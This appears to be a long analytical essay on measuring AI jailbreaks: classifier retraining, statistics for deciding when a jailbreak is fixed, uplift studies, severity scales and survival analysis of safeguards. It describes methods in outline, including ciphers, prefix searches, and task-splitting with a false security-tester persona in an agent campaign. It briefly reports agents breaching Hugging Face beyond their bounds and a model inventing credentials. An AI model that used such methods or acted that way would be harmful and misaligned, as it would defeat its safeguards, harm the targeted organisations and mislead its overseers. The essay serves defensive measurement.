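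Peng and colleagues chose six jailbreak strategies, including one that hides the request in a cipher and one that fills a long prompt with examples of a model giving harmful answers. For each strategy, they gave the defender a handful of successful attacks. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations that made other harmful requests, a step they call proliferation. The defender used the originals, the imitations and harmless prompts to update a filter in front of the model.

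Peng and colleagues tested five ways of updating the filter on three models, GPT-4o and two small open ones. The best was to retrain a classifier that reads the user's prompt. After retraining on one example of each attack strategy, the classifier cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of variants the defender had not seen, such as Morse code where the examples had used other ciphers, by a factor of more than 15.

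Most of the benefit came from the imitations. When the classifier trained only on the original examples, attacks of both kinds together still succeeded 12% of the time. With the full set of imitations, the rate fell to about 1.3%.

The retrained classifier refused harmless users only slightly more often than the original did. Peng and colleagues measured this with WildChat, a collection of real questions to ChatGPT. They had set the classifier's threshold to keep refusals at their original level. But they had also trained it on WildChat questions, and they acknowledge that this probably accounts for part of the good result. A programmer whose questions resemble attacks more than the average WildChat question does might fare worse, as Fable 5's users did.

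A 15-fold reduction in the success rate gives less protection than it seems to if an attacker can retry. A variant that worked 60% of the time before the update would work 4% of the time afterwards, so 17 independent attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. The variants were also set in advance, but a real attacker would see the refusals and look for something that the new classifier misses. Peng and colleagues say that attackers who know the method might design attacks around it.

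They name two further conditions: the developer has to notice the jailbreak, and the first few successes must not do serious harm. The method therefore suits misuse that takes many exchanges with the model, because the developer can react partway through, but it is a poor defence if the misuse needs only one answer.

Researchers have since built systems that update themselves. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a small guardrail model in commercial use. Software agents search its live traffic for failures. When they confirm a new jailbreak or kind of harmful content, they start a round of updates and return an improved model. The evaluation covers six rounds, three jailbreak techniques and three kinds of harmful content.

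*GuardrailAgent* (2026) adds a search of the open web for jailbreak prompts, papers and community write-ups. In tests with ten jailbreak strategies and over 1,400 harmful queries, the full system detected 93.9% of attacks. In a separate test of how fast it adapts to attacks it has missed, its average detection rate reached 80% after 90 adversarial prompts, so one attack in five still got through. Both systems help the developer respond faster, but neither establishes a point after which the jailbreak no longer works.

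### The dispute over speed

Google and some of the researchers who report jailbreaks openly disagree about how long a fix takes. In October 2025 Google started a programme that pays for reports of flaws in its AI products, but it excluded jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company as saying that such a programme isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues". In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), who both lead security work at Google, direct people to the products' feedback buttons. These record the context and the model version, which Google's safety teams need for "long-term, model-wide safety training".

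Barton-Cooper and Gleave reject a similar claim from Google, that fixing these problems takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, as Peng and colleagues had done. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's feedback buttons, which let them mark an answer as unsafe but not describe the method that produced it. They got no acknowledgement. The lack of a way to describe the method is a serious weakness if the developer wants to block a technique, because the developer can learn little from a single bad answer about how to stop the next one.

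As with OpenAI's objection, the two sides are talking about different repairs. Anthropic took less than three weeks, from the directive to the announcement, to train a classifier against one technique, have the government test it, and prepare to restore the service. It had exceptional reasons to hurry because its best models were offline, so this shows how quickly a fix can be made more than how long one usually takes. Google is describing retraining the model itself, which is slower. But a company can block a technique while it retrains the model, so the slowness of retraining is a weak reason for not collecting reports.

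Some of the delay comes from how companies handle reports rather than from engineering. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, then called xAI. The report included evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, companies that do respond set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act. Anthropic has since promised to begin preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

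No developer's average time to fix a jailbreak is public, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish such figures for each model. That body would first have to decide when a jailbreak counts as fixed. Somebody has to try the attack again after a company announces countermeasures, because the announcement doesn't show that they work. *For Research Purpose Only* (He and Li, 2026) disclosed an attack and later tested it on a more recent OpenAI model.

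### Fixed to a stated level

A workable definition of "fixed" needs a numerical threshold. A jailbreak is fixed to level *x* if an attacker who makes *N* attempts, using a stated set of variants, has at most a probability *x* of getting a harmful answer. The developer also has to state who or what judges whether an answer is harmful. Because a developer can reach a very low *x* by blocking nearly everything, it must also report how many more harmless requests are blocked after the fix.

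Suppose a tester tries the jailbreak 300 times after the fix and never succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is no higher than about 1%. At a rate of 1%, the probability of 300 straight failures would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. In general, *T* attempts without a success put the upper limit at roughly 3/*T*. A single success among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

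A 1% success rate is low for someone who tries once, but by the repeated-attempt formula, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. After 300 clean trials, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the chance of success is at most 1% for one attempt and at most 63% for 100. The table gives these upper limits, at 95% confidence, for a clean test of each size.

| Trials without a success | Attacker makes 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
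|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

To show that an attacker has at most a 1% chance of succeeding with a jailbreak, a tester needs about 300 trials in which it fails for every attempt the attacker can make. An automated test can run the 30,000 trials needed to cover 100 attempts, but a judge that wrongly flags 1% of answers will produce about 300 false positives, and a person will have to read them all.

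The choice of *x* also determines when a jailbreak counts as fixed. Imagine that a developer hears of a jailbreak on 1 March. On 4 March it deploys a quick filter that cuts the success rate per attempt from 40% to 5%, and on 25 March a retrained classifier cuts it to 0.5%. For a single attempt, the jailbreak lasted three days after the report if *x* is 10%, and 24 days if *x* is 1%. The average duration *d* in the exposure formula could therefore differ eightfold between two developers who did identical work but chose different values of *x*. If *x* is 1% for 100 attempts, neither change fixed the jailbreak, because a 0.5% success rate per attempt still gives a 39% chance of at least one success.

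The set of variants matters just as much. Suppose the tester spreads the 300 trials evenly over 30 variants, of which 29 never work and the last works one time in five. The average success rate is 0.67%, well under the limit. There is an 11% chance that all ten trials of the last variant fail and the test records no successes. An attacker who finds that variant needs about three attempts for an even chance of success. A developer should therefore report the worst variant as well as the average, and keep some variants out of the classifier's training, as Peng and colleagues did.

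All these figures assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts aren't. A classifier that blocks a prompt once will probably block it every time, so a tester learns little more from 300 repetitions of one prompt than from the first. Replaying a list of old prompts also can't measure the success of an attacker who adapts after each refusal, and who therefore succeeds more often than the formula predicts.

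Account bans work in the opposite direction, by cutting the attempts short. Anthropic keeps Fable 5's customer data for 30 days partly so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and it relies on monitoring to detect and shut down successful attacks. Let *p* be the chance of success per attempt and *b* the chance that the developer closes the account after a failed one. The chance that the attacker succeeds before losing the account is

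*p* / (*p* + *b* − *pb*)

With *p* at 1% and *b* at 5%, this is about 17%, compared with 63% for someone who can always make 100 attempts. Bans are less effective if accounts are easy to replace. If the same attacker has five accounts and the developer doesn't link them, the chance rises to 60%. A developer that can link an attacker's accounts could keep the chance of success at a given level with a more lenient classifier, which would block fewer programmers who only want to debug their code.

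## From bypassed safeguard to harm

An attacker who gets an answer from a jailbroken model before losing the account has bypassed the safeguards but has not yet harmed anyone. The attacker must still gain something from the answer that other tools would not have supplied, then use it to hurt someone. Researchers who study software flaws rarely need to separate these steps, because they usually happen together in an exploit.

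A working PHP2Shell request immediately gives the attacker control of a server, but a jailbreak usually delivers text or code to the person who asked for it. A plan for breaking into a hospital's network doesn't compromise the network by itself. The attacker still has to work out whether the plan is any good, carry it out and avoid getting caught, and the AI developer can't see most of this.

A sexual image of a child does harm as soon as a model produces it, and a defamatory article on a public website may too. But the misuse that worries governments most, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, normally does harm only after further steps.

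### The chain as a calculation

The chance that one attacker causes harm through a jailbreak is a product of three probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(bypass) × P(gain | bypass) × P(harm | bypass and gain)

"Gain" here means uplift, or how much more the attacker can do with the jailbroken model than with other available tools alone. "Harm" means harm that would not have happened without that gain. Multiplying by the number of attackers gives the expected number of additional harmful incidents. The figures below are invented and describe two imaginary models.

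| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| People who try to misuse it in a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of a bypass | 30% | 1% |
| Chance of a gain, given a bypass | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of harm, given a gain | 2% | 10% |
| Expected bypasses | 300 | 10 |
| Expected harmful incidents | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Model A has 30 times as many bypasses as Model B but half the expected harm. Its attackers mostly get things they could have found with a search engine, while the few who get past Model B's safeguards get something valuable.

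The probabilities have to be conditional because the people who beat a safeguard aren't a random sample of those who try. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten of 1,000 would-be attackers are experts. Half of the experts get past the safeguards, and one in ten of those causes harm. Of the 990 novices, 5% get past, and one in 10,000 of those causes harm. The expected number of incidents is about 0.5, nearly all from the experts. Multiplying the 1,000 attackers by their average bypass rate and their average chance of causing harm once past would give 0.06, about eight times too low.

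Most published figures concern the first probability. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. In its November 2026 tests, that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. There is much less evidence on the other two probabilities.

### The jailbreak tax

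A judge who labels an answer harmful usually can't tell whether the instructions in it would work. Few people can grade a bomb design, and testing one would be dangerous. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using harmless questions with known answers and making models refuse them. The researchers instructed or trained some models to refuse mathematics or biology questions. For another model, they reworded school arithmetic problems to be about bombs. They then applied eight jailbreaks and checked whether the answers were correct.

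They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of the model's accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

(accuracy without safeguards − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy without safeguards

The jailbroken accuracy counts only questions that the model answered, so refusals don't affect it. A model that gets 90% right normally and 45% right when jailbroken has a tax of 50%. Filling the prompt with examples of a compliant AI reduced accuracy very little. Attacks in which a second AI model keeps rewriting the prompt reduced it far more, by up to 92% in mathematics. Two jailbreaks with the same attack success rate could therefore differ greatly in how useful their answers were to the attacker.

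Those were older models, mostly from Meta's Llama 3.1 family, and the jailbreak tax has since fallen. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, at maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7%.

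Much of the difference came from ciphers. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks encode the request to hide it from the safeguards, so the model has to decode it before answering, and Haiku 4.5 often failed to do so. The tax was also higher on questions that needed more reasoning. Averaged over all models, it was 21.8% on the most reasoning-heavy set and 12.0% on the set that relied most on recall.

A capable attacker can choose the best of the 28 jailbreaks, so their average does not represent what that attacker can achieve. The best in Zhu and colleagues' tests was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that searches for text to put in front of a request so that the classifier lets it through. The request itself is unchanged, so the model has nothing to decode. On the three models that Anthropic protects with its strongest classifiers, the method evaded the classifier for 92 to 100% of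 harmful biology requests and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. A cipher based on Fibonacci numbers evaded it for 52 to 92% and reduced accuracy by about a third.

The evasion rates come from only 25 requests, so 92% means 23 of them. Multiple-choice questions may also hide some of the damage, since an impaired model can still guess correctly. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, which requires a series of actions, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals by an average of 40%. Jailbreaks may therefore still substantially reduce performance on long tasks. For single questions, though, the results support the advice of Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, that developers should not count on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

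### What a good answer is worth to a novice

Even a correct answer may not help someone who can't act on it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest randomised trial of this question in a physical laboratory. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience five tasks that together imitate the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were switched off, so this second group had roughly the access that a successful jailbreak would give.

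Over eight weeks, 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

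AI may still have given some uplift that the trial failed to detect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The result is stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a smaller one, at least for those models and users.

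However, in a study of biology tasks done entirely on computers, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts without AI on three of the four task sets that had expert results. The models often did better alone than with novices using them, so the novices were not using the models' full capabilities.

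One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work needs manual skill, which is hard to convey in text. Another is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis of the trial's transcripts by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, found that the models' advice was often wrong. For example, a mid-2025 model might recommend the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to join them, where a 2026 model gets both right. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the trial's estimate of 1.4 is probably too low for current models, though nobody has yet published a trial of the same size that tests them.

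There is almost no direct evidence on the last probability, that a gain leads to harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports an indirect estimate from forecasters, who expected that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. A fivefold gain for some people need not multiply the total risk by five. If those people accounted for a quarter of the original risk and the risk from everyone else stayed the same, the total would be 0.75 + 5 × 0.25, or twice what it was. The forecast is only an opinion, though, and the forecasters may have had different reasons for it.

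### Scoring a jailbreak by what it adds

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which scores each jailbreak on four axes. Anthropic developed the scale with its Project Glasswing partners after the dispute over Claude Fable 5.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools? | Other tools do the same | Expert-level output with severe consequences if misused |
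| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the technique into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted reporter | Already public |

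The four scores add up to one of five levels: None (CJS-0), Low, Medium, High and Critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or public it is.

Adding the scores is consistent with multiplying the probabilities in the chain, because Anthropic describes the scale as logarithmic in spirit, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original quantities. Capability gain corresponds to the second probability in the chain. The other three axes mostly concern how many people could use the jailbreak and for how many purposes. None of the four measures whether anyone has used it to cause harm.

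Assessors may raise the level given by the total if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they may not lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak produced one exceptionally dangerous output, because no fix is likely soon, or because it could be combined with another open jailbreak. This rule is sensible for deciding what to fix first, since overlooking a serious jailbreak is worse than rushing to fix a minor one. But any errors of judgement in these adjustments make the levels too high, so a summary of many CJS levels would tend to overstate the danger.

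Anthropic illustrates capability gain with two hypothetical jailbreaks involving Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The first lets a model find the flaw in December 2021, when by assumption no other tool could. This jailbreak is serious because it gives attackers a new capability. The second lets a present-day model find the same flaw. Every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. The severity differs because other tools have improved, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

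IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* gives Log4Shell a score of 10, the maximum, on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard severity scale for software flaws. A server that still runs the unpatched software is as easy to take over as it was in 2021, and the number of other tools that can find the flaw makes no difference to the server's owner.

CVSS also differs in that it starts from the worst case and allows later reductions, whereas a CJS assessment starts from a minimum and allows only increases. According to the CVSS SIG's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, the Base score describes the worst case, regardless of the system. Organisations should then adjust it for the threat and for their own environment, so a flaw that nobody is attacking can end up with a lower score. The difference may be smaller in practice because, as Resilient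 Cyber complains, many organisations never make these adjustments.

The Log4Shell example means that a jailbreak can stop mattering without anyone fixing it. If other tools offer attackers the same help by March and the developer blocks the jailbreak in June, the attackers' advantage from the jailbreak ended in March. A weaker version of this occurs in software, where patching one vulnerability does little for a server that has another that is easy to exploit. But that depends on the particular server, whereas a new tool can remove a jailbreak's advantage everywhere at once.

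### Which tools to compare with

The CJS scale measures how much a jailbreak gives attackers beyond what existing tools already offer. If a rival company releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of the well-defended model therefore score as less severe, even though attackers now have more help available than before. The lower score correctly reflects what each jailbreak adds, but it is a poor guide to whether the world is getting safer.

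Risk can also build up in steps too small to notice. Suppose each of ten successive models gives attackers 10% more help than the best model before it. A jailbreak of any one of them adds little compared with its predecessor, but by the tenth the help has grown by a factor of 2.6. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, would show the whole increase, but it would also count help that attackers can now get elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question. A developer could reasonably publish both comparisons, using the one with the previous best model to decide which jailbreaks to fix and the one with the fixed baseline to track the total danger.

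The Forum, an association of AI developers, has since proposed its own rating system for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on 10 November that the system is modelled on CVSS and grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's four axes. Agreement among developers would make their scores easier to compare, but it wouldn't settle who should do the scoring. Resilient Cyber warns that a scale run by the companies whose models it grades will have a credibility problem, and would prefer an independent standards body. The baseline leaves companies considerable room for judgement, because a company that wants a low score only has to find another tool that does roughly the same thing.

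### Most software flaws do no harm either

A security researcher could object that none of this is special to jailbreaks, since attackers never use most software vulnerabilities, and the figures support this. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found evidence of exploitation for 3,758 vulnerabilities in November 2026, roughly 1.1% of the about 327,000 records on the CVE list earlier that year. Mosk's starting figure for 13 large US companies was similar, about 1.4% within a month of disclosure. Both figures miss attacks that nobody noticed, but even if the true share were five times as high, the great majority of flaws would have gone unused.

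Severity scores don't identify that small minority well. Resilient Cyber cites research that found that choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced CVSS-based deadlines for federal agencies with a decision procedure that takes account of whether attackers are using the flaw. Many organisations also consult the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days.

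The contrast between "harmful" vulnerabilities and "harmless" jailbreaks is therefore exaggerated. The practical difference is that security researchers can estimate how likely a flaw is to be exploited. An exploit leaves traces on the victim's machine, the victim's security firm may recognise the flaw, and the CVE number lets everyone record the attack under the same name. EPSS bases its predictions on records of past attacks and more than 1,400 characteristics of flaws.

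Evidence that a jailbreak led to harm is split between the developer and the victim. The developer can see the conversation but usually not what the user did next. The victim of a scam or an intrusion sees the attack but usually can't tell whether a model helped, let alone which jailbreak the attacker used. A jailbreak equivalent of EPSS would need a list of past jailbreaks showing which ones led to harm, and no such public list exists. Developers could start one by recording the findings of their misuse investigations, using shared names for the techniques.

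### When the model carries out the attack

A harder objection is that jailbreaking an agent can lead directly to a security breach, much as an exploit does. Agents are models that can run programs and use other people's systems over the internet, so a jailbroken agent might break into a company's network.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations. The operators told the model that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was doing defensive tests. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, and that people made only a few important decisions in each campaign. The group broke into a small number of its targets.

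In a case like this, a bypass leads to harm much more directly. Nobody had to read a plan, understand it and carry it out by hand, so the attackers' own skill mattered less. The results of the novice trial don't apply here, because an agent can attack a computer network without a person doing the work manually.

However, an attacker who bypasses a safeguard must still take further steps to cause harm. The safeguards failed throughout the campaign, but most of the roughly thirty targets apparently were not breached. To get into a network, an agent still needs a weakness there, such as an unpatched program or a stolen password, and the network's owner can remove it. Anthropic also reported that the model sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret discovery. An attacker who has to check for such mistakes gains less from the automation. Models have improved a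 great deal since then, so the low success rate in 2025 is a poor predictor of how often attacks with a current model would succeed.

Agent attacks may at least be easier to measure. The developer's servers handle each step, so they can record which targets the agent attacked and whether it got in. The developer could then estimate, rather than guess, the chance that a bypass leads to harm. It would still need a separate estimate for each use of the same jailbreak. Resilient Cyber points out that a jailbroken customer-service chatbot and a jailbroken agent with access to a company's live systems pose entirely different risks, even if the technique is the same.

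Some intrusions by agents involve no jailbreak. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from an internal environment that was supposed to be secure. No outside user had tricked them into it. A count of jailbreaks would omit this incident, even though the victim suffered the same kind of breach.

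### Reading a jailbreak count

The exposure formula, 1 − *e*^(−*rd*), gave 33% for four universal jailbreaks a year, each lasting a tenth of a year. If only one of the four lets attackers do anything they couldn't do with other tools, the rate that matters for harm is one a year, and the share of time with a useful jailbreak open falls to 9.5%. A risk estimate based on that share should likewise include only the extra harm that attackers would do with the jailbreak.

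Publishing the number of jailbreaks at each severity level would be better than publishing one total, but combining those counts into a score requires choosing weights. For example, one developer might have 60 jailbreaks at CJS-1 and another a single jailbreak at CJS-4. If each level is three times as serious as the last, the CJS-4 jailbreak counts as much as 27 at CJS-1, and the developer with 60 looks worse. If each level is five times as serious, it counts as much as 125, and the other developer looks worse. Anthropic says only "several times", which could mean three or five. Until someone can tie the levels to observed harm, a developer should publish the separate counts, with the date of each assessment and the tools used for comparison, so that others can rescore the jailbreaks when those tools improve.

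## Measuring how long a safeguard holds

A developer can avoid much of the trouble with counting jailbreaks by measuring how long a safeguard withstands attack before somebody finds the first jailbreak. This is comparable to how long a software flaw stays hidden, which researchers already estimate. To measure it, the developer has to define when the measurement starts, what event ends it, and how to count the time in between.

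### The event and the start

The time a safeguard holds should be measured up to the first jailbreak that meets a criterion set in advance. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a test of Anthropic's classifiers in which testers were given eight harmful questions and asked to find a single jailbreak method that worked on all of them. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as an answer from a model without safeguards.

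The success criterion limits what the test can measure. In an earlier round, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), testers were paid once they got answers with half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to continue. Their times therefore don't show how long a jailbreak giving full detail would take. The successful testers also seem to have exploited the grading more than the classifiers, so some recorded events may be failures of the judge.

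*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes recording how many harmful requests each tester has got answered after each amount of time, instead of choosing a single event to time. This keeps more information, but a developer that wants one number still has to choose a point on the resulting curve.

Measurement should start at the model's release or at the last change to its safeguards, because attackers face a different defence after each change. A jailbreak's "introduction date" is much less useful. Programmers add software flaws at different times, so Alexopoulos and colleagues could calculate a separate lifetime for each one. But a jailbreak that works on an unchanged version of a model would have worked as soon as the developer released it, so all jailbreaks of that version have the same introduction date, even if someone wrote the prompt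 years earlier for another model. If a user finds one on day 90, that may only mean nobody had tried it before.

### Days, hours, attempts or money

Engineers can measure a machine's reliability by its time to failure, because a machine in use is always under some load. But a computer system that nobody attacks can go without an intentional breach indefinitely, however weak it is. For this reason, *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) proposed measuring the effort that attackers spend, which could include working time, money and experience.

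Which of two models appears to hold out longer can depend on the unit of measurement, such as days or hours of work. In this invented example, a company hires 50 testers to attack Model A for eight hours a day, and they break it on the fifth day. One hobbyist attacks Model B, spending 40 hours over two months and using a script to send most of the prompts. Work costs $100 an hour, and each attempt costs two cents.

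| Clock | Model A | Model B | Which held longer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar days | 5 | 60 | B, by a factor of 12 |
| Expert hours | 2,000 | 40 | A, by a factor of 50 |
| Attempts | 30,000 | 90,000 | B, by a factor of 3 |
| Money | $200,600 | $5,800 | A, by a factor of 35 |

The number of days a safeguard holds mostly reflects how much attention the model gets, though a developer needs that number to plan its response. The number of attempts matters for monitoring, because each attempt is a chance to notice the attacker. Money is a suitable measure for automated searches, but the amount needed depends on how sensibly the attacker spends it. Timm and colleagues put the cost of a universal chemical jailbreak of Grok 4.5 at $102 for an attacker who screens candidates cheaply first, and at $719 for one who gives every candidate the full test.

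Hours and attempts are also hard to record accurately. The testers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* reported their own development time. The query count excluded testers if the classifier refused 5% or less of their queries, to leave out people who were using the programme for something else. This filter is sensible, but it would also exclude an attacker skilled enough to avoid most refusals.

### Searches that end without a jailbreak

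The hazard is the chance that a safeguard fails in the next hour, or at the next attempt, given that it has held so far. A survival curve shows the share of searches that have not yet succeeded after each amount of effort. If *h*₁ is the hazard in the first hour, *h*₂ in the second and so on, the share surviving *t* hours is

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*<sub>*t*</sub>)

With a constant hazard of 1% an hour, for example, 37% of searches would still be unsuccessful after 100 hours.

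Many searches stop before they succeed because money or time runs out. Statisticians call these results censored observations. Each gives only a lower bound on the time needed to succeed, since a search that stopped at 100 hours would have needed more than 100.

Suppose ten testers separately look for a universal jailbreak of the same safeguard, and each has at most 100 hours. Four succeed, after 10, 25, 40 and 80 hours. The average of those four times is about 39 hours, but this understates how long it takes to break the safeguard, because it leaves out the other six testers, who each searched for more than twice that long without success.

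If the hazard is constant, its best estimate is the number of successes divided by the total hours spent. The successful testers spent 155 hours and the others 600, so the hazard is 4/755, or about 0.53% an hour. The average time to a jailbreak is the inverse, 755/4, or about 189 hours. This estimate is very uncertain because there were only four successes, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 74 to 690 hours.

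| Hours spent on each search | Still unsuccessful in the test | Predicted by a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% |
| 25 | 80% | 88% |
| 40 | 70% | 81% |
| 80 | 60% | 65% |
| 100 | 60% | 59% |
| 200 | unknown | 35% |

A constant hazard fits the data reasonably well, but the estimated average of 189 hours is longer than any tester searched. The four who succeeded may have known a kind of attack that the other six would never have thought of. In that case, the survival curve would stay at 60% however long those six continued, and the average time would be infinite. Littlewood and colleagues also suggested that even unlimited effort might not produce a breach. Searches of 200 hours would help to decide between these explanations, because a constant hazard predicts that 35% of testers would still be unsuccessful, while the alternative predicts 60%.

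The hazard can also fall because a test pools requests of unequal difficulty, as in Biroli's experiment. The developer can avoid assuming how the hazard changes over time by publishing only the part of the curve that the test reached: 10% of searches succeeded within 10 hours and 40% within 100. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to the number of answers a model generates before one is unsafe. For some prompts the chance may be one in a million per answer, which no affordable test would reveal. The method therefore predicts a lower bound for each prompt, chosen so that, for example, 90% of prompts take at least as many answers as their bound.

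The guarantee holds even if each attempt depends on the previous ones, as it does when an attacker adapts. But it assumes that future prompts come from the same population as the test prompts, and attackers have good reason to look for unusual ones. It also requires testers to set the budget for each prompt before they see any answers. The same condition applies to the ten searches. If testers could quit whenever they felt stuck, they would tend to stop the searches that were least likely to succeed. The calculation would treat those searches as typical and underestimate how long the safeguard holds.

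If none of the ten had succeeded, there would be no average to calculate. The rule that gives an upper limit of 3/*T* after *T* trials without a success would put the hazard at no more than about 0.3% an hour. Again assuming a constant hazard, the average time would be at least 333 hours. Timm and colleagues' figures above $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are lower bounds of this kind.

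Models that refuse the same requests can still differ greatly in how likely they are to produce harmful text. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, studied four small open models that each refused 100 out of 100 harmful requests when they always chose the most likely next word. The researchers then followed other likely continuations and added up the probability of the harmful ones. The total was 21% for a Mistral model and 0.4% for two Qwen models. With the most effective of 18 jailbreak templates, it rose to 78% for the Mistral model and about 91% for the Qwen models. A developer therefore can't infer a safeguard's hazard under attack from how the model responds to plain requests.

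### A hazard for each attack strategy

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, February 2026) applied these methods to jailbreaks of AI agents in seven languages. It used 44 harmful tasks, each worded in four ways, for a total of 176 prompts. For each prompt, one AI model wrote up to ten attack strategies, each with an innocent-looking persona and a plan that split the task into small steps. A second model played the persona in a conversation of up to ten turns and rephrased its request after a refusal. Two AI judges checked for refusals and for completed steps.

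The researchers counted a jailbreak when the agent had completed every step of a plan, and then moved on to the next prompt. If all ten strategies failed, they treated the prompt as censored at ten. In English, the attacks succeeded on 85% of prompts against Qwen3-Next, 60% against Gemini 3 Flash and 44% against GPT-5.1, so more than half of the observations for GPT-5.1 were censored.

They also proposed a score that rewards early discovery. It adds up the cumulative share of prompts jailbroken after each of ten strategies. If the first strategy jailbreaks 60% of prompts and later ones add no more, the score is 6. If the same 60% are jailbroken only by the tenth, the score is 0.6. The success rate is 60% in both cases.

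To compare languages, Talokar and colleagues used a Cox model, a standard tool in medical statistics. For task *i* and strategy number *s*, it takes the form

*h*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s* | language) = *h*<sub>*i*0</sub>(*s*) × *e*^*β*

Here *h*<sub>*i*0</sub>(*s*) is the hazard in English, which can vary between tasks and from one strategy to the next. The factor *e*^*β* is the hazard ratio of the other language. A ratio of 1.5 would raise a hazard of 10% per strategy to about 15%. Because each task has its own baseline, an unusually hard task can't make one language look safer than another. The table gives 95% intervals for the hazard ratios.

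| Language | Qwen3-Next | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
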